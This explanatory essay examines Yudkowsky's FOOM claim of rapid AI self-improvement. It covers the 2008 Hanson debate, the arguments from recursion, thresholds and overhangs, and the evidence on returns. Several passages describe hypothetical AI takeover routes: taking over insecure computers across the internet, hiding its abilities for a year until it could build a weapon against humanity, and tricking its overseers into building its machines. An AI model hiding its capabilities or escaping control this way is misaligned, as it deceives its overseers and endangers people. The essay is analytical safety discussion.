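# FOOM: Yudkowsky's Claim of Very Rapid AI Self-Improvement, and Whether It Could Be Effectively Instantaneous

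## What is FOOM, and how fast did Yudkowsky say it would be?

FOOM is a sudden and very large rise in the ability of one artificial intelligence, caused mainly by the AI improving itself. Readers associate the word with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought the rise would take weeks or hours. The word is a sound effect for something going up all at once, not an acronym. The foreword to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book that collects the posts, uses "foom" as shorthand for AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly.

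How an AI could improve itself depends on how AI models are improved. A present-day model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. Thousands of chips work for weeks or months while a program adjusts the numbers towards values that give better outputs. Running the trained model uses the finished weights, and producing one answer takes very little computation compared with training. To get a better model, researchers think of a better method or gather better data, test the idea on small models, and then train a new large model or give the old one more training. An AI that took over the researchers' job would have to do the same work. It might do the thinking in minutes, but the tests and training might not speed up as much, and much of the disagreement about speed is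 about how long those steps would take.

### Good's argument, and the words that grew up around it

The idea behind FOOM is much older than the word. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and everything else.

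"Unquestionably" is stronger than Good's premises justify. A machine could satisfy them whether it took ten years or ten minutes to design a slightly better one. The premises also don't settle how much better each new machine is. The gains could shrink with every round until progress stalls not far above the level of the best human engineers. Good's argument implies improvement, but any estimate of its speed needs a separate argument.

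The loop itself is called recursive self-improvement, a term people use in a narrow and a wide sense. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the narrow sense, in which an AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. If an AI is asked to write a chess program, it uses its existing abilities to produce something separate from itself, but if it is asked for a better way of storing and recalling memories, it may be able to install the result in its own code. It then does everything a little better, including the next round of redesign. Yudkowsky dismissed the reply that humanity was already improving itself through farming and science, because neither rewired anybody's brain.

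Forethought uses "recursive self-improvement" far more broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work. This broader sense suits today's models better, because nobody can edit trained weights the way a programmer edits source code, and the "self" that improves is usually a successor model. It also makes recursive self-improvement much easier to find. Engineers using an AI to tidy up their laboratory's training code would count, but that is very little evidence about whether a FOOM is coming.

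Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months (some definitions go down to minutes), and a soft one lasts years to decades. A takeoff might be soft because the learning methods need more computing power than the available chips can provide, or because the AI has to wait for real-world feedback. A FOOM happens to a single system or project, whereas "hard takeoff" refers only to speed, so all the world's leading AIs could go through one together. Many people use the two terms interchangeably.

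### The claim of December 2008

Yudkowsky stated the claim most precisely in his post "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He wrote that at some point in the development of AI, we are likely to see a "fast, local increase in capability".

Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He said most people who objected to the scenario objected to this speed.

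"Local" meant that one AI would pull far ahead while the rest of the world continued at its old pace. Hanson disputed this part. He could imagine sudden jumps in growth, but he expected them to be worldwide.

A FOOM in Yudkowsky's sense is also large. It ends with an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. He thought this would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He suggested the AI might get it by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a seventy-two-hour turnaround. His own example therefore includes a three-day wait for a delivery. The hours in "weeks or hours" can only be hours spent thinking or spreading to more computers, because getting something made also depends on the supplier's schedule.

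The three parts, size, speed and locality, don't have to occur together. If fifty roughly level companies used AI to develop decades' worth of technology in ten years, the advance would have the size but not the speed or locality. One laboratory's system might instead overtake every rival in a week and then stop a little past the best human engineers, which would be fast and local but smaller than what Yudkowsky described. Someone who says "I don't believe in FOOM" may be denying any one of the three, so it helps to ask which.

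Later the same month, Yudkowsky (2008) listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why*, without arguing for them. The list adds two things to the definition. The first is a starting point. He counts time from when an AI becomes able to improve itself "sustainably, strongly", which he placed at, or probably well before, the point where it could write its own textbooks on AI theory. This excludes the decades in which humans slowly build the AI. It also excludes some kinds of self-improvement. As a commenter on the post pointed out, a program that learns to optimize loops in computer code can speed up its entire codebase, including itself, but then has nothing further to do. Programmers have had such tools for decades, and none has led to sustained self-improvement.

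Yudkowsky's other addition is a calculation of how many steps a processor completes over human timescales. At 2 gigahertz, a processor completes two billion steps a second, one after another. He put this at about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. A century therefore contains only about ten thousand times as many steps as a week, a range he called a narrow window. Self-improvement might need far fewer steps, or far more. In a post that Hanson quotes in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky concluded that an AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole" and that people would see it either as stuck or as going FOOM, with little in between.

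This is rather weak support for "weeks or hours." The arithmetic gives the time that a certain number of steps would take, but nobody knows how many steps are needed. It also counts only steps inside a processor and leaves out everything else that takes time. It does work well as a challenge to the assumption that AI progress must run at a pace people find comfortable just because all previous progress did.

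Yudkowsky did not rely heavily on this speed. He wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if FOOM took two years, about a hundred times longer. Two years would not count as "fast" under the definition he had given earlier that month, which contrasted weeks and hours with years. He forecast weeks or hours but thought his wider argument could accommodate a couple of years, so an objection could refute the forecast without refuting that argument. One commenter remarked that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have a year to destroy it. The reply was that this would still be a local FOOM, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. This slower version of the argument depended more on FOOM being local.

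### The timescales before and after

Twelve years earlier Yudkowsky had offered a much more dramatic figure, and a much simpler argument for it. His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Now let the researchers who produce the doublings be computer programs, as fast as humans at the outset. They work for two years and computers become twice as fast. The researchers run on those computers, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The following two take six months, then three months, and so on:

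2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum never passes four, however many terms it has, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996), a message to a mailing list of technological optimists, quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that computer power "goes to infinity" four years after computers that do research reach human equivalence.

The first doubling takes two years, half of the four-year total. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times faster and about 34 hours remain for all the later doublings. Of the timescales Yudkowsky has put forward, this is probably the closest to "instantaneous", but the near-instant phase comes only at the end of four years that begin with machines already as good at research as people.

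Hanson replied in two lines that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the sped-up researchers experience them. Both points are good, but the second is more important because the effect depends on research speeding up exactly as much as the chips do. If some part of the work doesn't speed up, the doubling times stop halving and no longer add up to only four years.

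By 2008 Yudkowsky more or less agreed. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he quotes the old question of what happens when computers are doing the research and says it now sounds "horrifyingly naive" to him, because "that's not really how it works at all". He kept it only to illustrate that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not. So "weeks or hours" did not come from the 1996 series, whose derivation he had dropped. He still expected great speed, but now because of how minds improve and what a self-improving mind could suddenly acquire.

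Between those two dates, in an essay of about 2006, he wrote only that an AI might increase in intelligence "extremely fast". He again gave few numbers after 2008. Yudkowsky (2013), in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to Good and restated the thesis as a chain of ever smarter machines that could continue until they vastly exceed human intelligence. The key issue, according to the report, is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more an AI improves when it uses its added ability to improve itself. This is a better question than how many weeks the process would take, because you could work out the time from the returns. The abstract gives no figure for either.

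In 2021 Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds again, this time with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected a much more gradual takeoff. By then much of the disagreement was about how smooth progress would feel to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Yudkowsky's answer that progress can look gradual afterwards, to someone who knows which measure to plot, without looking gradual at the time on the measures people care about. The post gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, reaching about 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. The growth rate never changes, but in the seventh year the AI goes from well below an average person to beyond any person. The example does show that steady growth can be surprising, but the jump takes a year, so a defence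 of "weeks or hours" would need a stronger argument.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is mainly about what a superhuman AI would do once built. Readers can evaluate that argument without deciding how long the final stage of the AI's development took.

Yudkowsky does not use the word "instantaneous" in his December 2008 definition or anywhere in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he says only that a FOOM would have a top speed "that a human would regard as 'fast'". In another post from the same week, he asked readers to picture a successful AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, but this describes only one event within a FOOM, the takeover of existing machines. "Instantaneous" overstates his claim, because the shortest unit he used for the whole rise was hours.

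### How the word has loosened

Others soon described their own versions. The blogger Scott Alexander once described a hard takeoff in which a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great open problems of mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. A month is at the slow end of what Yudkowsky had in mind, but the jump in ability is, if anything, larger.

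More recent usage extends the term further, to processes that take months. In the discussion around *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant endorses a "relatively-slow-foom". He expects humans and AI systems to build the first few generations of self-improving AI together, taking a few months for each. Three such generations would take most of a year, before any runaway improvement began. Others in these debates accept that automation speeds up research, which brings more automation, and call that recursive self-improvement, but they expect it to take years and reject the idea that it could take days.

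Some longtime participants object to this looser usage. One of them quoted the 2008 definition and complained that a few years is "a ton slower" than what Yudkowsky was talking about, and that newcomers miss how fast people originally meant. He is right about the definition, but Yudkowsky had also called a two-year rise a FOOM by the end of that month, so both sides can quote him. The looser usage still has a drawback. If someone predicts a three-year "foom" and it happens, that shows that AI can speed up AI research, which Hanson never denied, but not that anything similar can happen in a week.

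## Why did Yudkowsky expect self-improvement to run away?

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would run away because an AI that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning as it went. He argued that earlier progress had been steady because evolution and human brains each worked at a roughly constant strength. He made this case in two posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", which also describe several ways an AI's ability could jump without this feedback loop.

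### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky's argument starts by dividing history into layers. Natural selection built brains. Brains invented methods for finding things out, such as mathematics and science. Those methods produced knowledge, such as how gravity works, and people use that knowledge to solve practical problems like designing a bridge. Progress in some of these layers leads to further progress. Knowing some physics makes it easier to learn more, and better farming supports more inventors. But advances in the top layer, such as better bridges, have never changed the bottom layer, the neurons people think with.

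He then asks how fast each layer grew while the one beneath it stayed constant. Natural selection works through small variations on what already exists, and he treats its strength as roughly constant over the history of animal brains. During that time, brains improved roughly linearly, perhaps with a slight acceleration. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, and people have used them to increase technology and production exponentially (by a similar percentage each year) or somewhat faster.

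When an AI rewrites how it stores memories, it connects the top layer to the bottom, because solving a practical problem changes the system that solves problems.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. Writing m for the yearly payment and t for the number of years, the total is

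y = mt

If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, the payments grow too, because they depend on how much the owner already has:

dy/dt = my

Here y is the amount owned, dy/dt is how fast it grows, and m is now the interest rate. The solution is y = e^(mt) for each starting dollar, which is compound interest. Suppose the bond cost $100. After thirty years, an owner who spent the interest has received $300 and still has the $100 bond. An owner who reinvested the interest once a year has about $1,745.

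Feeding the output back into the input can change the shape of growth without making it fast. Money in a bond that pays ten per cent a year takes about seven years to double, and each later doubling takes just as long if the rate stays the same. A reader made much the same point in a comment on "Hard Takeoff", noting that m can take any value, so nobody can work out the speed from the equation without estimating m. An AI might do better than a bond because its "interest rate" could rise as it got better at finding improvements, but whether the rate would rise is in dispute.

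Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations of this kind. He used them to explain why he didn't expect the old trends to continue once an AI was improving itself.

### The keyhole

A closed loop can also produce very little improvement, as in two examples Yudkowsky gave. An optimizing compiler, which speeds up code, gains perhaps 50 per cent when run on itself and then stops improving. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb, including those for revising rules. This worked for a few rounds before progress stopped. Both programs were far less capable than the people who wrote them, and each could find only a few improvements.

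A young AI would be in the same position, and would stall almost immediately on its own. But its programmers would keep working on it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to further ones, and then it would take off. This is why a long record of stalled programs did not reassure him.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to run away, with very little in between. For an AI to improve at a pace people find comfortable, each round of improvement would have to make the next one harder by almost exactly as much as the AI had become better. If the problems got harder faster than that, progress would stall, and if they got harder more slowly, it would run away. Yudkowsky called the gap between these outcomes the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was very unlikely to pass through it. He didn't supply the numbers needed to work out how narrow the gap is.

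Yudkowsky thought history made a gentle takeoff even less plausible, since neither evolution nor human technology had slowed down in the way a gentle takeoff would require. He admitted that these trends might change once AI passed the range anyone had observed, or that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

The second loophole seems larger than Yudkowsky allowed. Researchers in many fields find that the easy ideas are used up first. In "Hard Takeoff" he compared this story to a fairy tale, and asked why the easy improvements should run out at or before the human level rather than far beyond it. That is a good reply to the claim that AI must stop at about the level of a clever person, but a weaker one to the claim that the problems simply keep getting harder, since this could slow the whole rise without stopping it at any particular level.

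Another reader objected that the keyhole claim is convincing only if no part of the process has negative feedback, which slows growth more strongly as growth speeds up. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns. He said human economies do have negative feedback from bureaucracies that expand in good times, but that this comes from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and an AI could simply remove whatever was slowing it down. An AI probably could remove bureaucratic obstacles, but it's harder to see how it could eliminate the wait for experimental results.

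He also withdrew one of his premises, the casual statement that human knowledge grows exponentially, in a postscript to "Recursive Self-Improvement". He was willing to believe people had produced more goods since 1938 than in all earlier history, but he wasn't sure it made sense to say the same of knowledge. If knowledge has grown more slowly than production, then unchanging human brains have produced less impressive growth for the self-improvement loop to build on.

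### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's favourite analogy for a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. In 2008 he compared a k of 0.9994 with a k of 1.0006. After ten thousand generations of fissions, the first reaction has shrunk to about a four-hundredth of its original size, and the second has grown about four hundredfold. An AI's self-improvement would likewise die out or grow depending on whether each improvement leads, on average, to less or more than one further improvement of similar value.

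Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first reactor to pass this threshold, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942, the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each earlier pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last one, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later.

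The level rose that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, from fragments that take a while to break down. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died, so its growth had to wait for the late neutrons. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

Yudkowsky took this as a warning. Fermi understood uranium well enough to know when the reaction would stop levelling off, but someone who just kept adding bricks and watching the instruments could have caused a disaster. Nobody understands the design of minds as well as Fermi understood uranium, so it isn't safe to assume that an AI will keep improving gradually because it has so far.

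The example supports him on that, but it fits poorly with his keyhole argument. The reaction in the Chicago reactor grew at a pace that people could watch and stop, rather than fizzling or exploding, because a tiny part of the process was slow and the rest couldn't sustain itself without it. k determines only whether something grows, and how fast it grows also depends on how long each generation takes. If every round of AI improvement has to wait for one slow step, the AI might improve at a manageable pace even with a k above one.

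Yudkowsky was aware of this, and said he was not arguing by analogy. His fast scenario needs an AI that is "prompt critical", meaning it can use its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or getting hold of computers that already exist, without waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had also named the middle case between the "fizzle" and the "explosion". In an "intelligence combustion", k is only slightly above one and AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, with no single system mattering much. He associated this view with Hanson. He still expected an AI to hit either a "bottleneck" or a "breakthrough", with a border between them that "need not be wide".

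### Jumps that need no loop

Yudkowsky called recursion the biggest reason to expect a hard takeoff, but not the only one. An AI's ability might also jump because of a threshold in the design of minds. His example was humans and chimpanzees. They share 95 per cent of their DNA, by the figure he used, and their brains have much the same layout, though the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Yet people have been to the Moon, and four chimpanzees working together can't replace one person. Perhaps a few final changes made an adequate mind enormously more capable, and a few final changes to an AI might do the same.

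He called this only a light suggestion. The two lineages had millions of years to diverge, long enough for a series of changes that built on each other. Evolution also can't assemble parts that are useless until the last one is added, because every step has to be useful when it appears. So anyone who believes in a final set of changes has to say what they were. He mentioned the brain's ability to model or control itself, and a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, though he wouldn't expect a change in motivation to produce a similar jump in an AI.

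A more serious objection, which Yudkowsky discussed at length in 2013, is that much of the gap may come from language. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge built up over generations, while each chimpanzee had to start almost from scratch. A species can cross that threshold only once, and an AI trained on human writing starts beyond it. Yudkowsky replied that a species as young as ours was unlikely to be 99 per cent of the way over such a threshold, rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. He also said he could already see other thresholds ahead, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code. He conceded that growth records can't easily confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. Even if he is right, the comparison with chimpanzees is about how much ability a small change in design can add. It's poor evidence about how long an AI would take, because evolution took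 millions of years to make the change.

An AI could also improve suddenly by gaining much more computing power. In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over badly defended computers all over the internet, or rents a bigger cloud. Breaking into computers wouldn't necessarily require genius, he thought, just the ability to read through a great deal of machine code looking for security holes.

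Yudkowsky guessed that an AI of middling sophistication might need 10,000 times the computing power to improve itself ten times as fast. That would cut the fifty years to five, still far longer than weeks or hours. The rest of the speed-up has to come from the self-improvement loop. Each improvement the AI makes now runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it helps more and leads to more improvements. Extra hardware could therefore push k from below one to above it, just as adding identical bricks to a uranium pile can.

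Yudkowsky contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which grew about fivefold in five million years (in 2013 he said fourfold), with a successful AI, which might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. This is a fair illustration of how little we can learn about the growth of software from the growth of animals. But he chose the figure of five minutes rather than calculating it from the size of the program or the speed of a network, and the example also depends on the AI being able to use the machines it finds and on nobody stopping it. He accepted that more hardware doesn't help a bad enough algorithm. He said that he wouldn't fear Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

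An overhang is a resource like this one that already exists and that an AI could suddenly start using. Yudkowsky thought the speed of ordinary chips was another. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, about twenty million times slower than a 2008 processor. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred sequential steps. He suspected that the brain does so many things in parallel mostly to make up for being slow, and that a mid-sized computer cluster with the right algorithms could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. If so, once researchers found those algorithms, thinking would jump to computer speed all at once, with no new hardware.

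Yudkowsky offered this as a suspicion, and one commenter called his account of the brain "patently false". Current AI doesn't support his suspicion especially well either, since training a leading model takes a lot more than a mid-sized cluster, although somebody may yet find algorithms that need far less. He also thought people make poor use of the experimental data they already have, so a better reasoner might learn a lot from old results before needing new ones.

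Yudkowsky was most willing to predict a jump when an AI becomes able to do AI theory the way human researchers do. He wrote that it must be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, and not just its own code. It could then apply its own ideas about how minds work to its entire design, instead of depending on ideas that people have had. He guessed that this would happen around the time the AI could handle most of what humans handle, and admitted that he didn't trust this intuition but had nothing better to go on.

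A commenter pointed out that this could make a FOOM much less surprising, because if the runaway can't start until an AI can rewrite the textbook, people might see years or decades of steadily improving AI first. Yudkowsky had allowed that the cascade could start at a lower level of ability, and in 2013 he argued that it probably would. Natural selection can't write a textbook either, yet it produced humans, although by one estimate that took 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. His middle guess was that an intelligence explosion needs much more than an improved compiler, but significantly less than many fast-running copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human intelligence.

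### Forecasting a speed without a formula

At the end of "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky wrote that because of all these complications, he didn't believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. He expected real life to have jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and recursion to amplify even small bumps. He therefore stuck to qualitative predictions, such as "AI go FOOM".

A commenter called Phil asked why that wasn't a reason to say "I don't know what will happen". He wrote that if you can't make quantitative predictions, you can't say the process might take an hour or a day but not six months.

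Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it has to pass through to hit the Earth. If the keyhole is small, you can expect a miss without knowing the path. He thought people find such forecasts startling because they mistake the narrow range of conditions they live in for everything that is possible. Most of the universe, for example, is far too hot or too cold for people to live in.

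Yudkowsky can reasonably bet that an AI's speed will miss the keyhole without knowing what that speed will be, but only if it could be almost anything. Phil had a reasonable objection to that assumption. People spend years building an AI at a human pace, and for some time afterwards it relies on the human economy for parts. It therefore starts out in the keyhole, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address how quickly it leaves.

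The argument also doesn't support "weeks or hours". If an AI misses the range that people find comfortable, it might take a thousand years or a thousandth of a second. Weeks are right next to that range, and missing it doesn't make a nearby value likely. Another commenter suggested a better approach: show only that growth must be *at least* a certain speed, which would be enough for a FOOM without knowing the exact path. But finding that minimum would still require evidence about returns.

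### Evidence on returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to collect that evidence. He looked at cases where more or better thinking was applied to a problem, and asked how much ability it produced. He was arguing against the view that each further gain takes ten times as much effort as the one before. If that view is right, an AI that reinvests its gains will stall very quickly.

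Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. If improvements had become drastically harder to find as brains got better, the later stages should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor with a much smaller brain, to *Homo erectus*. Brain size appears to have grown at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

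One objection is that evolution would have pushed much harder on brains once early humans were competing mainly with their wits, which could have hidden the rising difficulty of improving them. Yudkowsky agreed that the pressure had almost certainly increased, but answered with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and in a population of N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. So if each new improvement to the brain had raised fitness much less than the last, most would have disappeared and brains would have more or less stopped evolving.

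The argument from human evolution is probably the best in the report, but it has a gap that Yudkowsky acknowledged. If early humans preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer, a small gain in thinking could have led to many more offspring. An AI working on a hard technical problem wouldn't get that extra benefit. The evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level, while the argument about a runaway AI is mostly about what happens beyond it.

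Yudkowsky drew a more modest conclusion from brain size. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. When its algorithms improved, evolution could have saved energy by building a smaller brain that did the same work. Brains got bigger instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy. As he said, we can infer very little from this about how much it was worth.

In chess, better programs have helped far more than extra computing power. Each doubling of computing power raises an unchanged program's rating by about the same amount, which is discouraging for runaway self-improvement. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, about 500 points higher on a fifth of the computing power. This fits Yudkowsky's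 expectation that an AI would gain more from better algorithms than from better hardware. However, people found the better algorithms, so chess shows how much room there was for improvement but not whether a program could have made those improvements alone.

Yudkowsky's argument from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is more about how to extrapolate a trend. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power continued at the same slope past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had it backwards. He kept the claim from his 1996 argument that faster engineers should produce faster doublings, unless chips happen to get harder to make at exactly the rate that the engineers speed up.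 He is surely right that the old rate needn't continue, but he gave this argument little practical weight because he expected an AI to take over existing computers rather than wait for a new generation of chips.

The record of science supports Yudkowsky's argument least. The number of published papers grows exponentially, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If AI research works the same way, a laboratory could add thousands of artificial researchers and progress only slightly faster. Yudkowsky blamed these weak returns mostly on human institutions, which an AI wouldn't have to copy, though he admitted that the sociology of science wasn't his field. He also considered that discoveries may have to come one after another, which would leave extra scientists with little to do. In that case, adding AIs would help no more than adding people,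 and only faster thinking would speed up progress.

Yudkowsky did not claim that these cases establish a general law. Returns were good in some and poor in others, and he thought the next step was to write each side's assumptions down as explicit growth curves, so that people could check which ones were already inconsistent with the historical record. He said his own model "only made vague qualitative predictions", and he had very little idea how to put a probability on an AI taking off just because someone gave it more hardware. He thought even a successful formal model would probably settle only a few yes-or-no questions. He expected one of the answers to be that AI does go FOOM, but he did not claim to know how fast. He put the time an AI would spend improving itself before becoming superintelligent at "months or years, or days or seconds". That range includes his 2008 figures of weeks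 and hours, but also almost every other speed proposed in the debate.

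## How fast would it have to be to outrun people?

A rise in an AI's ability is effectively instantaneous if it finishes before the people who could change the outcome manage to act. How fast that is depends on who has to respond. An engineer watching a training run can stop it the same afternoon, but a parliament may need years to pass a law. Yudkowsky's 2013 range, from seconds to years, includes speeds that nobody could respond to and speeds that leave time for legislation.

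### What "instantaneous" can mean

People use "instantaneous" to mean three different things. In some mathematical models, such as Yudkowsky's 1996 series, growth reaches infinity on a particular date, but this is a property of the equations, and no real AI will become infinitely capable. A rise in capability might also finish before anyone notices it, which depends on how closely people are watching as well as on how fast the AI improves. Or people might see the rise coming and still be too late, because a company or government couldn't agree in time on what to do. This could happen even if the AI weren't improving especially fast.

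Outrunning people doesn't require a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. An AI that improved by five per cent every hour would have a smooth growth curve and still be about three times as capable after a day.

An AI might also hide its progress. The Astral Codex Ten post on Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year. The rise isn't very fast, but anyone judging the AI by its behaviour would learn about it only at the end.

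"Speed" is ambiguous too. It can mean thinking speed (how long an AI takes to work something out), improvement speed (how long it takes to produce a better AI) or speed of acting in the world (how long it takes to get something built or delivered). LessWrong's wiki entry *intelligence explosion* describes a hard takeoff as technological progress moving to the timescale of transistors instead of neurons, which treats thinking speed as improvement speed.

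*From AGI to Superintelligence*, in Situational Awareness, imagines a leading AI laboratory with more than 100,000 times as many automated researchers as it now has human ones, soon working at ten or more times human speed. Even in this very optimistic forecast, about a million times as much thinking could make progress in algorithms only about ten times faster, fitting about ten years' worth into one.

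### A year in thirty-one seconds

Yudkowsky's argument for very fast thinking starts from the gap in speed between neurons and processors, a factor of about twenty million for 2008 chips. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, used a smaller ratio and considered a human mind running a million times faster than normal. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the time for one subjective year is

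31,600,000 seconds ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 31.6 seconds

A thousand subjective years would take a little under nine hours. If the mind's supervisor left work at six in the evening and came back at nine the next morning, the mind would have had about 1,700 years to think.

Yudkowsky claimed that physics allows a brain this fast, but he did not claim that anyone was about to build one. In the same chapter, he guessed that the protein-ordering route to nanotechnology might take about a week. A mind sped up a millionfold would experience that week as over 19,000 years, which it could use to think of a quicker plan.

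His more recent figure is lower. It comes from *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, and the supplement argues that even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, an AI could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, a subjective year takes about 53 minutes, and a forty-year career takes about a day and a half.

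In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a statement about what is physically possible, not as a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if that needed many more than a thousand steps in a row, but they know of no scientific consensus on the number of transistors involved.

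The main problem with all these figures is that clock rate doesn't measure speed of thought. In one clock cycle, a chip can do only a very small step, such as adding two numbers. A language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time. For each piece, the chips have to work through many layers of calculation in order and also spend time fetching the model's weights from memory.

Suppose a model writes 100 words a second on chips running at 2 gigahertz. The chips go through twenty million clock cycles for every word, so their clock speed isn't a measure of how much faster the model is than a person. A person speaks at perhaps 150 words a minute, so the model produces words about 40 times as fast. That ratio measures only output. If the model needs ten times as many words as a person to solve a problem, it is only four times as fast at solving it, and if it never finds the solution,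 its writing speed doesn't matter.

Better chips and algorithms could make models think much faster than they do now, but clock rate alone can't justify forecasting a FOOM within hours.

Running more copies of a model is different again, because extra copies speed up only the work that they can divide among themselves.

### Three days for the aliens

Yudkowsky's May 2008 story *That Alien Message* makes humanity the fast mind. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that turns out to be a message. It stops after about six weeks, by which time people have received some four million bits. Ten years later another message arrives, and then another.

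People work out that each message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and that the pictures form a sequence, like the frames of a film. Physicists compare the pictures to learn how the objects move, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Much later, people conclude that the senders are aliens who are not very intelligent, and that our universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access and trick one of them into mixing some vials that arrive by post, which gives the humans machines of their own in the aliens' world. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

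The humans are therefore running about sixty billion times faster than the aliens, or 60,000 times faster than the mind in Yudkowsky's chapter. At that mind's millionfold speed-up, three days would have given them about 8,200 years. The story vividly shows what it would be like to be on the slow side, but its ratio isn't a reasonable estimate for a real AI.

Yudkowsky's stated moral was that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence he had. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepted that a given amount of data can teach only so much, but thought the limit was far beyond anything humans have achieved.

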